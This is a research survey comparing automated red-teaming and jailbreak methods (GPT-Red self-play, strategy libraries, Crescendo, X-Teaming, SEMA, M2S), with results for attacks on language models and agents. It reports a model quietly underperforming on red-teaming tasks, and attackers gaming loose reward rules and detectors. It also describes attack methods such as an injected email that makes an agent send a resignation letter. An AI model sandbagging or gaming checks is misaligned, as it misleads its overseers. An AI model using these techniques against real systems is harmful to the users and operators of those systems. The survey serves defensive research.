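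The ready-made library, built from runs on an older Gemini model, tripled the weaker attacker's success but barely helped the stronger one, Argon. When the attackers instead started with an empty library and recorded each strategy that worked, both gained 30 points over having no library. A stronger model can therefore still benefit from a scaffold, though Argon apparently gained much more from its own strategies than from another model's.

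Changing the model made an even larger difference. Without a library, Argon was 56 points ahead of 3.8 Flash. Its best library raised 3.8 Flash by 30 points, which still left it 26 points behind Argon without one. That gain may be smaller on more varied tests, because the 100 scenarios share one format, which makes it easier for strategies to carry over between them.

Extra information can also help a weak attacker. Gemini 3.8 Flash never broke Argon within 150 calls when it saw only Argon's actions, but it succeeded in 8% of scenarios when it could read Argon's chain of thought. Its success rate rose from 27% to 39% when the target was also Gemini 3.8 Flash. A developer testing its own model has this access, though an outside attacker may not. Output probabilities had a larger effect in Adversarial Reasoning, where they helped Vicuna, a weak attacker, reach more than three times PAIR's success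 rate against Llama 3 8B.

In some older results, attackers succeeded across even wider capability gaps. TAP, for example, used Vicuna to jailbreak GPT-4 Turbo, though it had a strong evaluator and could make far more than 25 queries. Specialised training can also make an attacker more effective than its general capability would predict. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red outperformed the general-purpose GPT-5.5 with the same number of target calls.

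### The forecast for human testers

Panfilov and colleagues conclude that human red-teamers' attacks should start to fail as targets improve, because a person's ability stays roughly fixed and the capability gap comes to favor the target. For example, the printed formula gives a tester who would score 0.90 on the benchmark a 65% success rate against a target at 0.80 and 11% against a target at 0.95. With the intercept's sign reversed, the rates are 90% and 38%. Success declines with either sign, but human testers stay useful for considerably longer with the reversed one.

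Kurakin and colleagues report that human red-teaming of prompt injection may be close to saturation. Attacks from a large public competition run by the security company Gray Swan succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Because these attacks were transferred to the newer models, the low success rates show that old attacks have stopped working, but they don't establish that a person who could probe the new model and adapt would fail.

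An exam score is also an odd measure of a human tester. The curve describes language models, and nobody has shown that it applies to people. People can spend weeks on one target, learn from colleagues, and use an attacker model as a tool, including by writing strategies for it, as the red-teamers working with Kritz and colleagues did. A tester who supplies ideas to the strongest available attacker benefits whenever that attacker improves, so the assumption that the tester's ability is fixed no longer holds.

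## Training the attacker

A developer can train a model specifically to attack instead of waiting for a stronger general model. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Supporters of this approach think attackers get their skill mainly from practice. They consider a scaffold useful chiefly as a practice environment that supplies a target to probe, feedback and rules about what counts as success, while the model works out the strategies itself.

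Researchers have trained attackers since the start of automated red-teaming, and the main difficulty has been keeping the attacks diverse as they become more effective. Perez and colleagues trained an attacker in 2022 that became far more successful but collapsed into one narrow style. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, reported that earlier methods had produced attacks that were diverse or effective but rarely both. The team therefore first generated a wide range of attack goals to give the attacker more varied tasks.

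By late 2025 OpenAI was training attackers against its browser agent, which reads pages and clicks on a user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains why OpenAI chose reinforcement learning. An attack on an agent may take dozens of steps to succeed or fail, and reinforcement learning can handle such late and infrequent rewards. It can also use more computing power to give the attacker more practice, and each new attacker keeps the planning ability of the model it starts from. In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, it instead sent the user's boss a resignation letter.

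GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is the largest published test of this approach.

### A target to practise on

GPT-Red trained mostly on prompt injection. In a typical scenario, an AI agent is partway through a task and about to read something an outsider could have written, such as a search result, an email or a downloaded file. GPT-Red can rewrite only that item, not privileged files such as the user's standing instructions to the agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original item, and it has a goal, such as extracting simulated private data or getting the agent to delete a directory. OpenAI made most of these scenarios by converting tasks it already used to train its production models, so the range of scenarios can grow with the models' abilities.

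The attacker tries its drafts on the target with a query tool. The tool returns the target's actions, the judges' feedback and often the probabilities the target assigned to its tokens. Adversarial Reasoning uses a similar signal. The attacker can also write code in its terminal to fill in templates, combine strategies or try many variants of a draft. In one scenario, it learned to find a secret number by narrowing the range with each query. GPT-Red can write its own search procedures during an attack, whereas TAP uses procedures written by people.

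Wallace and colleagues tested how much the tool helps without attack training by giving it to an internal OpenAI model that had not been trained to refuse requests. The attacker had to write a lower-priority message that made the target, a GPT-5-series model, break its developer's instructions. It either made its queries in sequence, seeing the result of each, or used best-of-N sampling with the same number of independent attempts. The attack success rate (ASR) rose with the number of queries in both conditions, but it was higher for sequential queries, and the gap tended to widen as queries increased.

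This is a much better test of reflection than PAIR's ablations because it matches the number of target calls and keeps the attacker the same. The gap also widens, as it would if the attacker were learning from the replies. PAIR gained little from its later steps, but it had only a refusal and a score, while GPT-Red's tool gives richer feedback. The result may therefore not carry over to outside testers, who see only text. Wallace and colleagues describe the two conditions as equal in compute, but the comparison counts calls to the target, and an attacker that rereads its earlier attempts before each new one probably uses more compute per call.

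### Attackers and defenders in the same training run

GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which attacker and target train against each other. The targets are called defenders here because they are learning too. Both sides start as strong reasoning models, and each round works like this:

1. The program picks a scenario and a defender, chooses where the attack will go, and gives the attacker a suitable goal.
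2. The attacker drafts and tests attacks with its tools, then submits one. The program discards the test runs, so only the submitted attack counts.
3. Automatic checks, some written in code and some run by language models, decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of zero.
4. The program inserts a valid attack into the scenario, and the defender continues its task from there.
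5. The program checks whether the attacker achieved its goal and whether the defender completed the user's task, and rewards each model accordingly.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The validity checks limit the attacker to what a real outsider could do. Someone who controls a web page can't change how the agent's search tool formats its results, but an attacker in training might learn to fake that formatting if doing so earned a reward. Some scenarios therefore require the attack to match the expected format of a tool's response, or limit the attack's length.

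Defenders facing planted instructions have to finish the user's task as well as resist the attack. Otherwise a defender could learn to resist attacks by ignoring every email and web page, which would make it useless.

For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the reply comes to the most harmful answer possible. The program rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation. It also rejects conversations that no plausible user would have.

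These checks don't remove every flaw in the rewards. In the direct-injection scenarios, where code tests whether the defender broke an instruction, attackers often learned to exploit ambiguous cases. A harmless request could make the defender technically break a rule without doing anything its developer would mind. The attacker still earned its reward, so some of its measured successes come from loosely written rules rather than weaknesses in the defender.

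### Why the opponents have to vary

In a smaller controlled experiment, self-play went through repeated cycles. The attacker found an approach that worked, the defender learned to resist it, and the attack success rate dropped until the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones at breaking almost every version of the defender, which suggests that the attacker was gaining general skill rather than only adapting to its latest opponent.

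Wallace and colleagues also tried training the attacker against a fixed defender. That attacker did well mainly against the model it had trained on, and it was more likely to collapse into a few strategies. Self-play with a single defender often led to the same collapse. They remedied this by training the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses, so that no single attack would work on all of them.

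Both changes are to the training set-up, and neither requires a person to write strategies. GPT-Red gets variety from the range of opponents and tasks rather than from written libraries or persuasion lists. The two approaches are compatible, since Wallace and colleagues found that the trained attacker was easy to steer with a few examples or general guidance about strategy.

For the full run, OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, which was its best model at the time, and used past models up to GPT-5.5 as defenders. It also mixed in ordinary training tasks so that the attacker would keep its general abilities. The run used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 production model.

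### GPT-5.5 before and after attack training

GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, so comparing the two in the same harness (the tools and code around the attacker) nearly isolates the effect of attack training. The main comparison used scenarios from a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals. The two percentages come from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red, and the paper by Wallace and colleagues describes the middle rows in words.

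| Attacker | Trained to attack | Could test drafts on the target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human competitors | n/a | n/a | 13% of scenarios |
| GPT-5.5, single attempt | No | No | About level with the humans |
| GPT-5.5 with the query tool | No | Yes | Significantly better |
| GPT-Red | Yes | Yes | 84% of scenarios |

Scaffolding and training both helped. The third row adds only the ability to query the target, which clearly improves an untrained model, and the fourth row adds only the training. GPT-Red was ahead of GPT-5.5 even at equal numbers of queries, so the extra queries it made when it had the choice don't fully explain its lead. It apparently learned both to use the scaffold more and to get more out of each use.

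The comparison with humans is less fair. Wallace and colleagues replaced the competitors' written attacks with new ones that GPT-Red could refine against a copy of the target. An outside competitor would not normally have the detailed feedback that GPT-Red's tool can return. The gap between 84% and 13% therefore reflects GPT-Red's greater access as well as its skill. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

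A second experiment used a different harness, in which the attacker had to get a coding agent built on GPT-5.4 mini to leak data in ten tasks that GPT-Red had not trained on. The attacker worked on one task at a time, chose the next and used what it learned in later ones. Wallace and colleagues ran GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 three times each and measured how successes increased with the total amount of text the attacker had written. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks that worked.

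Counting the attacker's text makes this a fairer test than counting queries alone, because it includes what the attacker writes while planning. GPT-5.5 could reflect, plan and reuse its experience, so lack of a scaffold can't explain why it stalled. The similar results on easy tasks suggest that a developer testing a weakly defended model may gain little from a trained attacker. But the test used only ten tasks on one small target, and a difference on the hard tasks may rest on a few cases.

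Some of GPT-5.5's deficit could come from reluctance rather than lack of skill, because it is a production model with safety training. Reinforcement learning that rewards successful attacks should make a model more willing to attack as well as better at it. Panfilov and colleagues removed refusals from their attackers for this reason. The problem may be growing, since *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that a newer OpenAI model quietly underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming.

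GPT-Red also attacked a real system, a vending machine in OpenAI's office run by an AI agent that takes orders and sets prices. It had a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It then achieved all three of its goals on the live machine: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, having a new item worth over $100 ordered and offered for the same 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. A single case can't establish a success rate, but this one shows that the attacker could work from incomplete knowledge of the target.

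### A small model trained on goals in plain words

The main GPT-Red comparison doesn't include a trained attacker that gets only one attempt and no feedback. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA tested such an attacker, using a much smaller model, in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (April 2026). They wanted it to pursue any goal described in ordinary language, including goals it had not trained on. Most trained attackers learn from a content-safety classifier, so they may get little practice at newer problems such as data leaks or unsafe code.

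The team took its goals from garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for vulnerabilities. For each goal, a large model, Qwen3 235B, wrote specific examples, ways of disguising the request and a rubric for judging replies. Combining the examples and disguises produced 36,220 different instructions for the attacker, Qwen3 8B. The attacker wrote one attack per instruction, the target answered, and a judge model applied the rubric. A successful attack earned a reward of 1, a failed attack 0 and badly formatted output −0.2.

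The "before" figures below are for the original Qwen3 8B, which received the same detailed instructions. The final tests targeted Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, both small open models.

| Goals and version of the attacker | ASR before training | ASR after training |
|---|---|---|
| Goals used in training, version chosen by validation score | 33.89% | 85% |
| New goals, same version | 20.87% | 29.35% |
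| New goals, best version trained against Qwen3 8B | 20.87% | 37.8% |

Training clearly helped even without search or reflection, but most of the benefit was specific to the training goals. In log-odds, the improvement on new goals was between a fifth and just over a third of the improvement on the training goals. The lower figure is the better guide to what a developer would get, because the 37.8% version was not the overall choice on validation scores, and a developer would have had to see the results on new goals to prefer it.

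Results on the training goals and the new goals are hard to compare for two reasons. A judge model scored the training goals with the same kind of rubric that had supplied the rewards, whereas garak's detectors, mostly pattern-matching programs, scored the new ones. An attacker that had learned to satisfy the rubrics would lose that advantage under the detectors. The large model also changed some new goals so much when writing the instructions that attackers scored zero on them before and after training. Including these goals lowers both averages and makes the improvement look smaller.

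The team also saw signs of overfitting. Three passes through the training data gave the best results on the training goals, but success on some new goals peaked earlier. Successful attacks from the best trained versions were slightly less diverse, on average, than those from the original model. Adding a reward for diversity improved both diversity and success on new goals in some runs, but made other runs collapse.

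Variety in training again mattered. In early experiments, Padmakumar and colleagues trained an attacker on a single goal, with a garak detector providing the reward. This attacker produced simpler attacks and more often exploited the detector instead of making the target misbehave. They found few such exploits when the attacker trained on many goals, each with its own rubric. Their instructions gave the attacker an example and a disguise each time, and its attacks tended to use both, so some of the planning came from the larger model. But the untrained attacker had the same help, so that help can't account for the gains.

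### What the training did for OpenAI's defenders

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to make its other models harder to attack. In the controlled experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: an untrained model, the same kind of model with the query tool, and an attacker trained through self-play. Defenders facing the trained attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust, so for this purpose a scaffold around a fixed model did not fully replace training.

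OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from the finished GPT-Red. GPT-Red then attacked it in the competition scenarios, with full use of its tools, and had a success rate below 4%. The production safeguards were switched off, so real attackers should do worse. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks saved from the competition, after a person corrected one grading error. OpenAI says in its announcement that the training did not affect the model's ordinary capabilities, which is some evidence that it had not simply learned to refuse more.

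The figure below 4% is a share of attempts, so it isn't comparable with the 84% of scenarios in which GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1. An attacker who kept trying could do much better than 4%. If each attempt had a 4% chance in every scenario, at least one of 25 independent attempts would succeed in 64% of scenarios. That share would be lower if GPT-5.6's weaknesses were confined to a few scenarios.

GPT-5.6 also had an advantage because it had learned from GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red had never trained against it. The low rate shows that GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red, even when GPT-Red could adapt during the test. The test didn't measure how well GPT-5.6 would resist a new attacker trained to break it.

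Later models continue the trend on OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes further training with the GPT-Red approach and gives the share of attacks that the model resisted. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports the figures OpenAI published in October for another model in the series. Turned into failure rates, the results are:

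| Model | Direct injections | Indirect injections |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% |

Direct attacks now almost never work in these tests. Indirect attacks are harder to stop, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) also noted for GPT-5.6. They also matter more for agents that read outside content. If the October test was the same as Astra's, GPT-6 Sol failed nearly 14 times as often as Astra on indirect attacks. The approach's success on one model evidently doesn't guarantee success on the rest of the series.

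An outside test suggests a smaller improvement. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. That chance was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra, roughly a threefold reduction, whereas failures on OpenAI's indirect test fell about eighteenfold. The different number of attempts doesn't explain the discrepancy, because if every attempt had the same chance of success, the Gray Swan figures would correspond to 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, a reduction of about three and a half times. Training against one family of attackers probably protects a model best against that family's attacks. The Gray Swan attacks may also be harder, since people selected them from large collections.

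OpenAI has tried to address this problem in its jailbreak tests. Half the prompts in each fixed test came from an attacker whose output had not been used for training. Another test used attackers that adapt over several turns and differ considerably from those used in training. Astra did better than earlier models on both kinds of test. These results are evidence of broader resistance, though OpenAI built both the tests and the training attackers.

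### Who could repeat the experiment

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal because it was trained to do harm, so outsiders can't run it against other companies' models or check whether a good scaffold around a newer model would match it. Nearly all of its published results are against OpenAI's own models, many of which served as defenders during its training. The competition scenarios were new to GPT-Red, but training against closely related models may still have helped.

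Few organisations could afford to repeat the full run, and those that could would also need a supply of realistic agent tasks and several strong defenders to train against. Many more research groups could run the NVIDIA experiment, but its attacker is far weaker and its targets are small. AutoRISE has no training cost because it improves its attacks by rewriting code. Nobody has compared these approaches at equal total cost, including training. A developer that tests many models can spread the cost of training over many tests, but a team with a single model to check would probably do better with a scaffold.

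GPT-Red's strengths are also mostly in prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues say it has had less training on jailbreaks, attacks over several turns and attacks that use images. Its results are therefore little evidence of whether trained attackers would beat scaffolded ones on HarmBench, the source of most of the evidence for PAIR, TAP and strategy libraries.

GPT-Red began as a leading reasoning model that could already plan, write code and use tools, so its results can't show that training would help a weak model as much. They also don't show that a specially trained attacker would stay ahead of newer general-purpose models for long. In the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, switching to a newer general-purpose attacker in the same scaffold more than doubled success against Gemini 3.8 Flash. The next general model might catch up with GPT-Red in the same way. OpenAI is responding by continuing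 to train stronger attackers, so that each can benefit from better base models as well as from practice.

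## Planning and adaptation at equal budgets

Attackers that plan and adapt usually get more tries than the attackers they beat. *AutoAdv* (2025), for example, reports a success rate of 86% for five-turn conversations and 35% for single messages, and attributes the difference to adaptation. But if all requests were equally hard, five independent messages with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once 88% of the time, so the comparison can't show how much adaptation helped. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw about which attack is better.

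If scaffolding helps, attackers that plan and reflect should still do better when every attacker gets the same number of tries and the same judge. If reasoning ability, general capability or training matters more, most of that advantage should disappear once the attackers also use the same model. Multi-turn attackers are a good test because they have the most to plan, including how to open, how to respond to each reply, and when to give up and start again.

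### Three ways to plan a conversation

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes Crescendo, the attack with the simplest plan. It opens with a general question about the subject and escalates gradually, referring to the target's own replies. The strategy is the same for every request, and the attacker model only has to write the next message.

Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming*, divide the work between several agents:

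1. A planner writes a set of plans for each request. Each plan has a persona, a context, an overall approach and an outline of the turns. The planner sees its earlier plans so that it can make the next ones different.
2. An attacker writes each message from the plan, the conversation so far and the scores.
3. A verifier rates each reply from 1 to 5. If the score holds or rises, the conversation moves to the next step of the plan.
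4. If the score drops, an optimizer criticizes the message in words and rewrites it, up to a set number of times.
5. If the plan runs out before the turn limit, the planner extends it.

*Strategize Globally, Adapt Locally* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes GALA, an attacker that also learns between conversations. It starts with six categories of tactic. After every reply, it updates a structured record of the conversation, including its estimated progress, the information still missing and the tactics it has tried. It then chooses a tactic, gives a reason and writes the next message. After a successful conversation, it can add a new tactic to its store and revise its notes on which tactics suit which requests. After a failure, it writes advice for its next attempt at the same request.

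All three attackers use reflection when they write the next message. X-Teaming also repairs messages that went badly, and GALA carries lessons from one conversation to another.

In a test of these lessons against Llama 3.1 8B, every version of GALA could have one more conversation after a failure. Without learning, GALA succeeded on 80 of 100 requests. Either kind of learning alone raised this to 83, and both together raised it to 87. The standard error of a difference like this is about five requests, so even the full gain could be chance. The version without learning still planned every turn and kept its record, but it only matched GOAT, whose tactics are fixed.

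Changing the attacker model had a larger effect. When Chen and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5 72B with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, GALA's success rate fell from 87% to 51%. GOAT's fell further, from 80% to 34%, which suggests that a larger scaffold helps a weaker model more.

X-Teaming tested different numbers of plans and revisions against a small Llama model with extra safety training. It reports percentages, which are consistent with a set of 41 requests, so the counts here are inferred. With no revisions, the attack succeeded on 29 requests using ten plans and on 40 using forty plans. With ten plans, allowing one revision per message raised the count from 29 to 38, and allowing two raised it to 40. The count fell to 37 with three or four revisions, which gives an idea of the noise.

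These changes all add target calls, but their results can be roughly compared. If plans succeed independently, doubling them from ten to twenty would raise the success rate from 71% to at most 91% (about 37 requests). Allowing one revision did about as well and probably needed fewer extra calls, because the optimizer runs only after a score drops. This is modest evidence that revising a message is a better use of calls than starting another conversation.

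X-Teaming's headline results came from much larger budgets. With ten plans, seven turns and four revisions, it could call the target up to 350 times per request if each revision uses one call. The 96.2% success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from a setting with 50 plans, ten turns and five revisions, which allows up to 3,000 calls. Successful conversations took about four turns, so most requests needed far fewer calls. In the same paper, X-Teaming scores 94.3% on GPT-4o and PAIR scores 39%, but PAIR stops at 90 calls by default.

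### The same limits for five attackers

Zhang and colleagues built MT-JailBench to measure an attacker's quality separately from the effects of its budget and judge. They rebuilt five attackers from interchangeable parts: a strategy, a generator, a refiner, a controller and an evaluator. Besides Crescendo and X-Teaming, they included Chain of Attack, which writes a sequence of messages in advance and checks whether the replies are getting closer in meaning to the harmful request. Foot-in-the-Door also writes its messages in advance, in order of increasing severity, and inserts an easier step after a refusal. ActorBreaker plans conversations around people or things connected with the request. All five used Qwen2.5 32B to write their attacks.

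The team ran each attacker on 159 HarmBench behaviours under two budgets. The large budget followed the attackers' original designs and allowed up to 50 calls to the target. The small budget allowed ten calls, at most three retries per message and no restarts. Both budgets limited conversations to five turns.

They also scored the results in two ways, once with each attacker's own judge and once counting only successes that all three judges in the study confirmed. The judges from Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door give a yes-or-no verdict. The third, which Crescendo, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker all used as their own, rates replies from 1 to 5.

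These are the average success rates over four targets: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B.

| Attacker | Own judge, 50 calls | Own judge, 10 calls | All judges, 50 calls | All judges, 10 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 88.7% | 68.4% | 38.9% | 32.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 85.9% | 81.5% | 19.5% | 19.2% |
| X-Teaming | 77.8% | 54.5% | 62.3% | 45.8% |
| Crescendo | 57.9% | 58.8% | 50.4% | 48.8% |
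| ActorBreaker | 53.0% | 23.8% | 34.0% | 16.7% |

Crescendo rose from fourth place in the first column to first in the last. Under the strictest conditions, it led on three of the four targets, and X-Teaming led on GPT-5. The two attackers that scored highest with their own judges and large budgets finished well behind.

The smaller budget hurt ActorBreaker and X-Teaming most, because both normally restart with a new plan when a conversation fails. The stricter scoring hurt Foot-in-the-Door most, cutting its success rate on GPT-4o from 86.8% to 17.6%. Chain of Attack's yes-or-no judge also counted fewer than half as many Foot-in-the-Door successes as Foot-in-the-Door's own yes-or-no judge. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a judge designed for one attack can overcount that attack's successes.

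The strict scoring probably makes these attackers look worse than they are. An attacker stops when its own judge accepts a reply, so one with a lenient judge stops at replies that a stricter judge would reject. Foot-in-the-Door might have turned some of those replies into real successes if it had continued. PAIR had the same problem in Franco's tests on Claude Opus 4.8. A fairer test would use the same judge for every attacker, both during the attack and afterwards. The three judges are all GPT-4o with different instructions, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between different models would be.

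Results can also differ between implementations of the same attack. Rahman and colleagues list a 46% success rate for Crescendo on GPT-4o, while MT-JailBench measured 74% with the large budget and 79% with the small one.

In the table's second-to-last column, which covers 50 calls and all three judges, X-Teaming, the planning attacker, beat Crescendo on every target, by 12 points on average. On GPT-5 its rate was 37.7%, compared with 19.0% for Crescendo. Planning therefore seems to help when an attacker has enough calls to use several plans. Zhang and colleagues emphasize the last column, in which the simple attacker wins.

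But the two attackers could not use their extra calls in the same way. X-Teaming could restart with up to ten different plans. Crescendo could only retry a refused message up to ten times instead of three, which did not improve its results. Repeatedly rewording a refused message evidently helps little, much like the later steps in PAIR. Testing whether X-Teaming's plans helped would require letting Crescendo restart too.

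### One strategy, many runs

Zhang and colleagues ran a version of that test. They kept X-Teaming's refiner and controller fixed and compared its generator with Crescendo's over 15 complete runs. X-Teaming's generator followed a different plan in each run, while Crescendo's used the same strategy every time, with a high sampling temperature to vary the conversations. Each run left out the behaviours that earlier runs had broken.

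Crescendo's generator broke most of its behaviours in the first few runs, while X-Teaming's improved more gradually, and the two ended at similar levels. X-Teaming's lead at 50 calls therefore probably came from its restarts rather than from a new plan for each restart. The beam search over AutoDAN-Turbo's library similarly seemed to gain mainly from extra calls.

The team also measured how similar the messages were between runs. X-Teaming's opening messages were slightly more varied than Crescendo's. On Llama 3 70B, for example, their average similarity was 0.756, compared with 0.784 for Crescendo's. Averaged over all turns, both scored 0.784. A separate plan makes conversations begin differently, but they seem to converge as they approach the same request.

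This experiment is good evidence against devoting part of the budget to elaborate plans, at least on targets like these. It doesn't show that planning is useless, because Crescendo's fixed strategy is itself a plan, written by people who had studied what works, and its instructions include worked examples. As with PAIR and the reasoning models in the Hagendorff study, much of the attacks' success seems to come from good human guidance.

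### Which parts make the difference

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues started with Crescendo and replaced one part at a time with the equivalent part from another attacker. The target was GPT-4o, with up to 20 calls. They tested generators first, then refiners, then controllers, and carried the best combination forward each time.

The choice of generator affected the success rate most. Replacing Crescendo's generator with any other reduced the rate substantially, whereas good choices of refiner and controller raised it moderately. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attackers under controlled conditions, write each message after reading the previous reply. The other three write their messages in advance and revise them when something goes wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that using the replies may explain the difference.

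If so, it matters a good deal where in an attacker the reflection happens. Reading a reply before writing the next message may help more than repairing a message after a refusal. The best generator reflects at every turn, so the claim that the generator matters most doesn't necessarily count against reflection.

The experiment put some planners at a disadvantage. To make the parts interchangeable, the team limited X-Teaming's generator to its first plan, ActorBreaker's to one actor, and Chain of Attack's to one sequence of messages. These attackers normally generate several and switch between them or choose the best. The order of the tests could also affect the result, because a refiner that works poorly with Crescendo's generator might work well with another. The target model, GPT-4o, is easy to attack by 2026 standards.

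Zhang and colleagues then combined the best parts into a new attacker, CrescendoX, which uses Crescendo's generator and X-Teaming's refiner and controller. They tested it on 21 targets with up to 20 calls and no restarts, using the five-point judge. It beat both Crescendo and X-Teaming on 19 of the targets.

| Target | CrescendoX | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 65.4% | 28.3% | 23.3% |
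| Grok 4.1 Fast | 81.1% | 49.7% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5 | 38.7% | 25.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.5% | 62.9% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.5% | 30.8% | 3.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.2% | 21.4% | 0.6% |
| Mean of all 21 | 71.0% | 55.5% | 50.7% |

The two losses, both on Claude models, and the win on Gemini 3 Pro are all small enough to be due to chance. The Gemini win is a difference of one behaviour out of 159.

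CrescendoX and Crescendo share a generator, so the average gain of nearly 16 points comes from the refiner and controller. This is weaker evidence for reflection at equal budgets than it looks, because the two methods can use very different numbers of calls within the same limit. Crescendo's controller retries a message only after a complete refusal, so a conversation without refusals takes five calls. X-Teaming's controller moves on only when a reply scores higher than every earlier one, so it retries far more often and can easily use all 20. The extra retries also give the judge more replies to pass by mistake, and the same judge decides the final result.

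Extra tries alone probably don't explain CrescendoX's advantage over Crescendo on Qwen 3.5 Flash. To get from 28.3% to 65.4% by repetition, Crescendo would need at least 3.2 independent runs per behaviour, which would take 16 calls if the target never refused and more if it refused often. The refiner and controller probably helped on this target. On an average target, two Crescendo runs could be enough to match CrescendoX, but nobody has published that comparison.

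The results are less informative about X-Teaming's plans. Without restarts, X-Teaming had one plan per behaviour, and Crescendo's fixed strategy beat it on 13 of the 21 targets. Under the same judge, X-Teaming with its large budget of 50 calls had higher success rates than CrescendoX with 20 on all four shared targets. On GPT-5, it reached 56.6%, compared with 38.7% for CrescendoX.

### Conversations written in advance

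Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, trained an attacker that does very well without reading the target's replies, which suggests that reading them may not be what makes Crescendo's generator good. SEMA writes all the messages of a conversation before sending the first. The researchers argue that this makes the search much smaller, because the attacker doesn't have to prepare for every possible reply. It also keeps the attacker from following a target's safe deflections into a harmless conversation, as attackers that respond to replies can do. TAP's off-topic filter deals with a similar problem.

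SEMA starts as an ordinary small model that first learns, from its own output, to produce conversations in the right format without refusing. Reinforcement learning follows. A program sends each conversation to a practice target, and an evaluation model scores the last reply:

reward = ½ × alignment × (risk + detail)

Alignment measures whether the reply still answers the original request, risk measures how harmful it is, and detail measures how specific it is. All three run from 0 to 1. Because alignment multiplies the rest of the reward, a reply on another subject gets almost no reward. When the team instead rewarded the attacker for avoiding refusals, the attacker learned to ask completely harmless questions.

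On 159 HarmBench behaviours, with one attempt each, SEMA averaged 75.0% across three targets, compared with 40.9% for Crescendo and 37.3% for X-Teaming. This comparison is unfair to Crescendo and X-Teaming, which rely on adapting to the target's replies. Feng and colleagues ran Crescendo against GPT-4.1 mini and X-Teaming against GPT-4o, then sent the resulting messages to the other targets, so Crescendo could adapt to only one of the three targets and X-Teaming to none.

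The comparison with Crescendo is fairer on GPT-4.1 mini, where SEMA still won, 79.8% to 47.8%. Jigsaw Puzzle, a human-written script that never adapts, reached 62.3% on the same target, so an attack can be strong without reading replies. But Jigsaw Puzzle did worse than Crescendo on the other two targets, even though Crescendo's messages there were reused.

Writing in advance doesn't explain SEMA's success either. Feng and colleagues trained two other versions with methods that learn from a fixed set of examples, and these averaged 24.6% and 26.8%, well below Crescendo. SEMA was instead trained with reinforcement learning, in which it received thousands of scores based on a target's replies. Because it had already used feedback in training, it could do without it during the attack. This supports the view that training determines an attacker's success, but it doesn't show that feedback has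 no value.

SEMA's lead was smallest on GPT-oss-20B, the target Feng and colleagues found most secure. On HarmBench, SEMA scored 39.0% to Crescendo's 35.2% under one judge, and the two tied at 15.1% under another. Crescendo again used messages written for GPT-4.1 mini, and it might have won if it had been able to respond to GPT-oss-20B's own replies. SEMA kept a larger lead on AdvBench, another list of harmful requests, but it had trained on 80% of that list.

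Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, took 537 successful jailbreak conversations by human red-teamers and combined the human messages from each into a single prompt, using one of three fixed layouts. The method, called M2S, needs no attacker model. On GPT-4o, the original conversations succeeded 71.5% of the time and the single prompts 89.0%.

The 89.0% figure counts the best of three single prompts, one for each layout, against one run of the conversation. Comparing one layout at a time makes the number of tries equal. Across four targets and three layouts, the single prompt did between 7.8 points worse and 14.3 points better than the conversation, and about 1.8 points better on average. It came out ahead in six of the 12 comparisons. The conversations were better at getting the most harmful answers, beating the single prompts in ten of the 12 comparisons when only replies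 with a perfect StrongREJECT score were counted.

M2S suggests that a target often doesn't need to go through a conversation to be jailbroken, but it provides little evidence about whether the attacker needs one. The human testers wrote their messages while reading replies, and the dataset includes only conversations that worked, so the prompts contain the results of their reflection. The multi-turn baseline had no live reflection either, because Ha and colleagues replayed the old messages to new targets.

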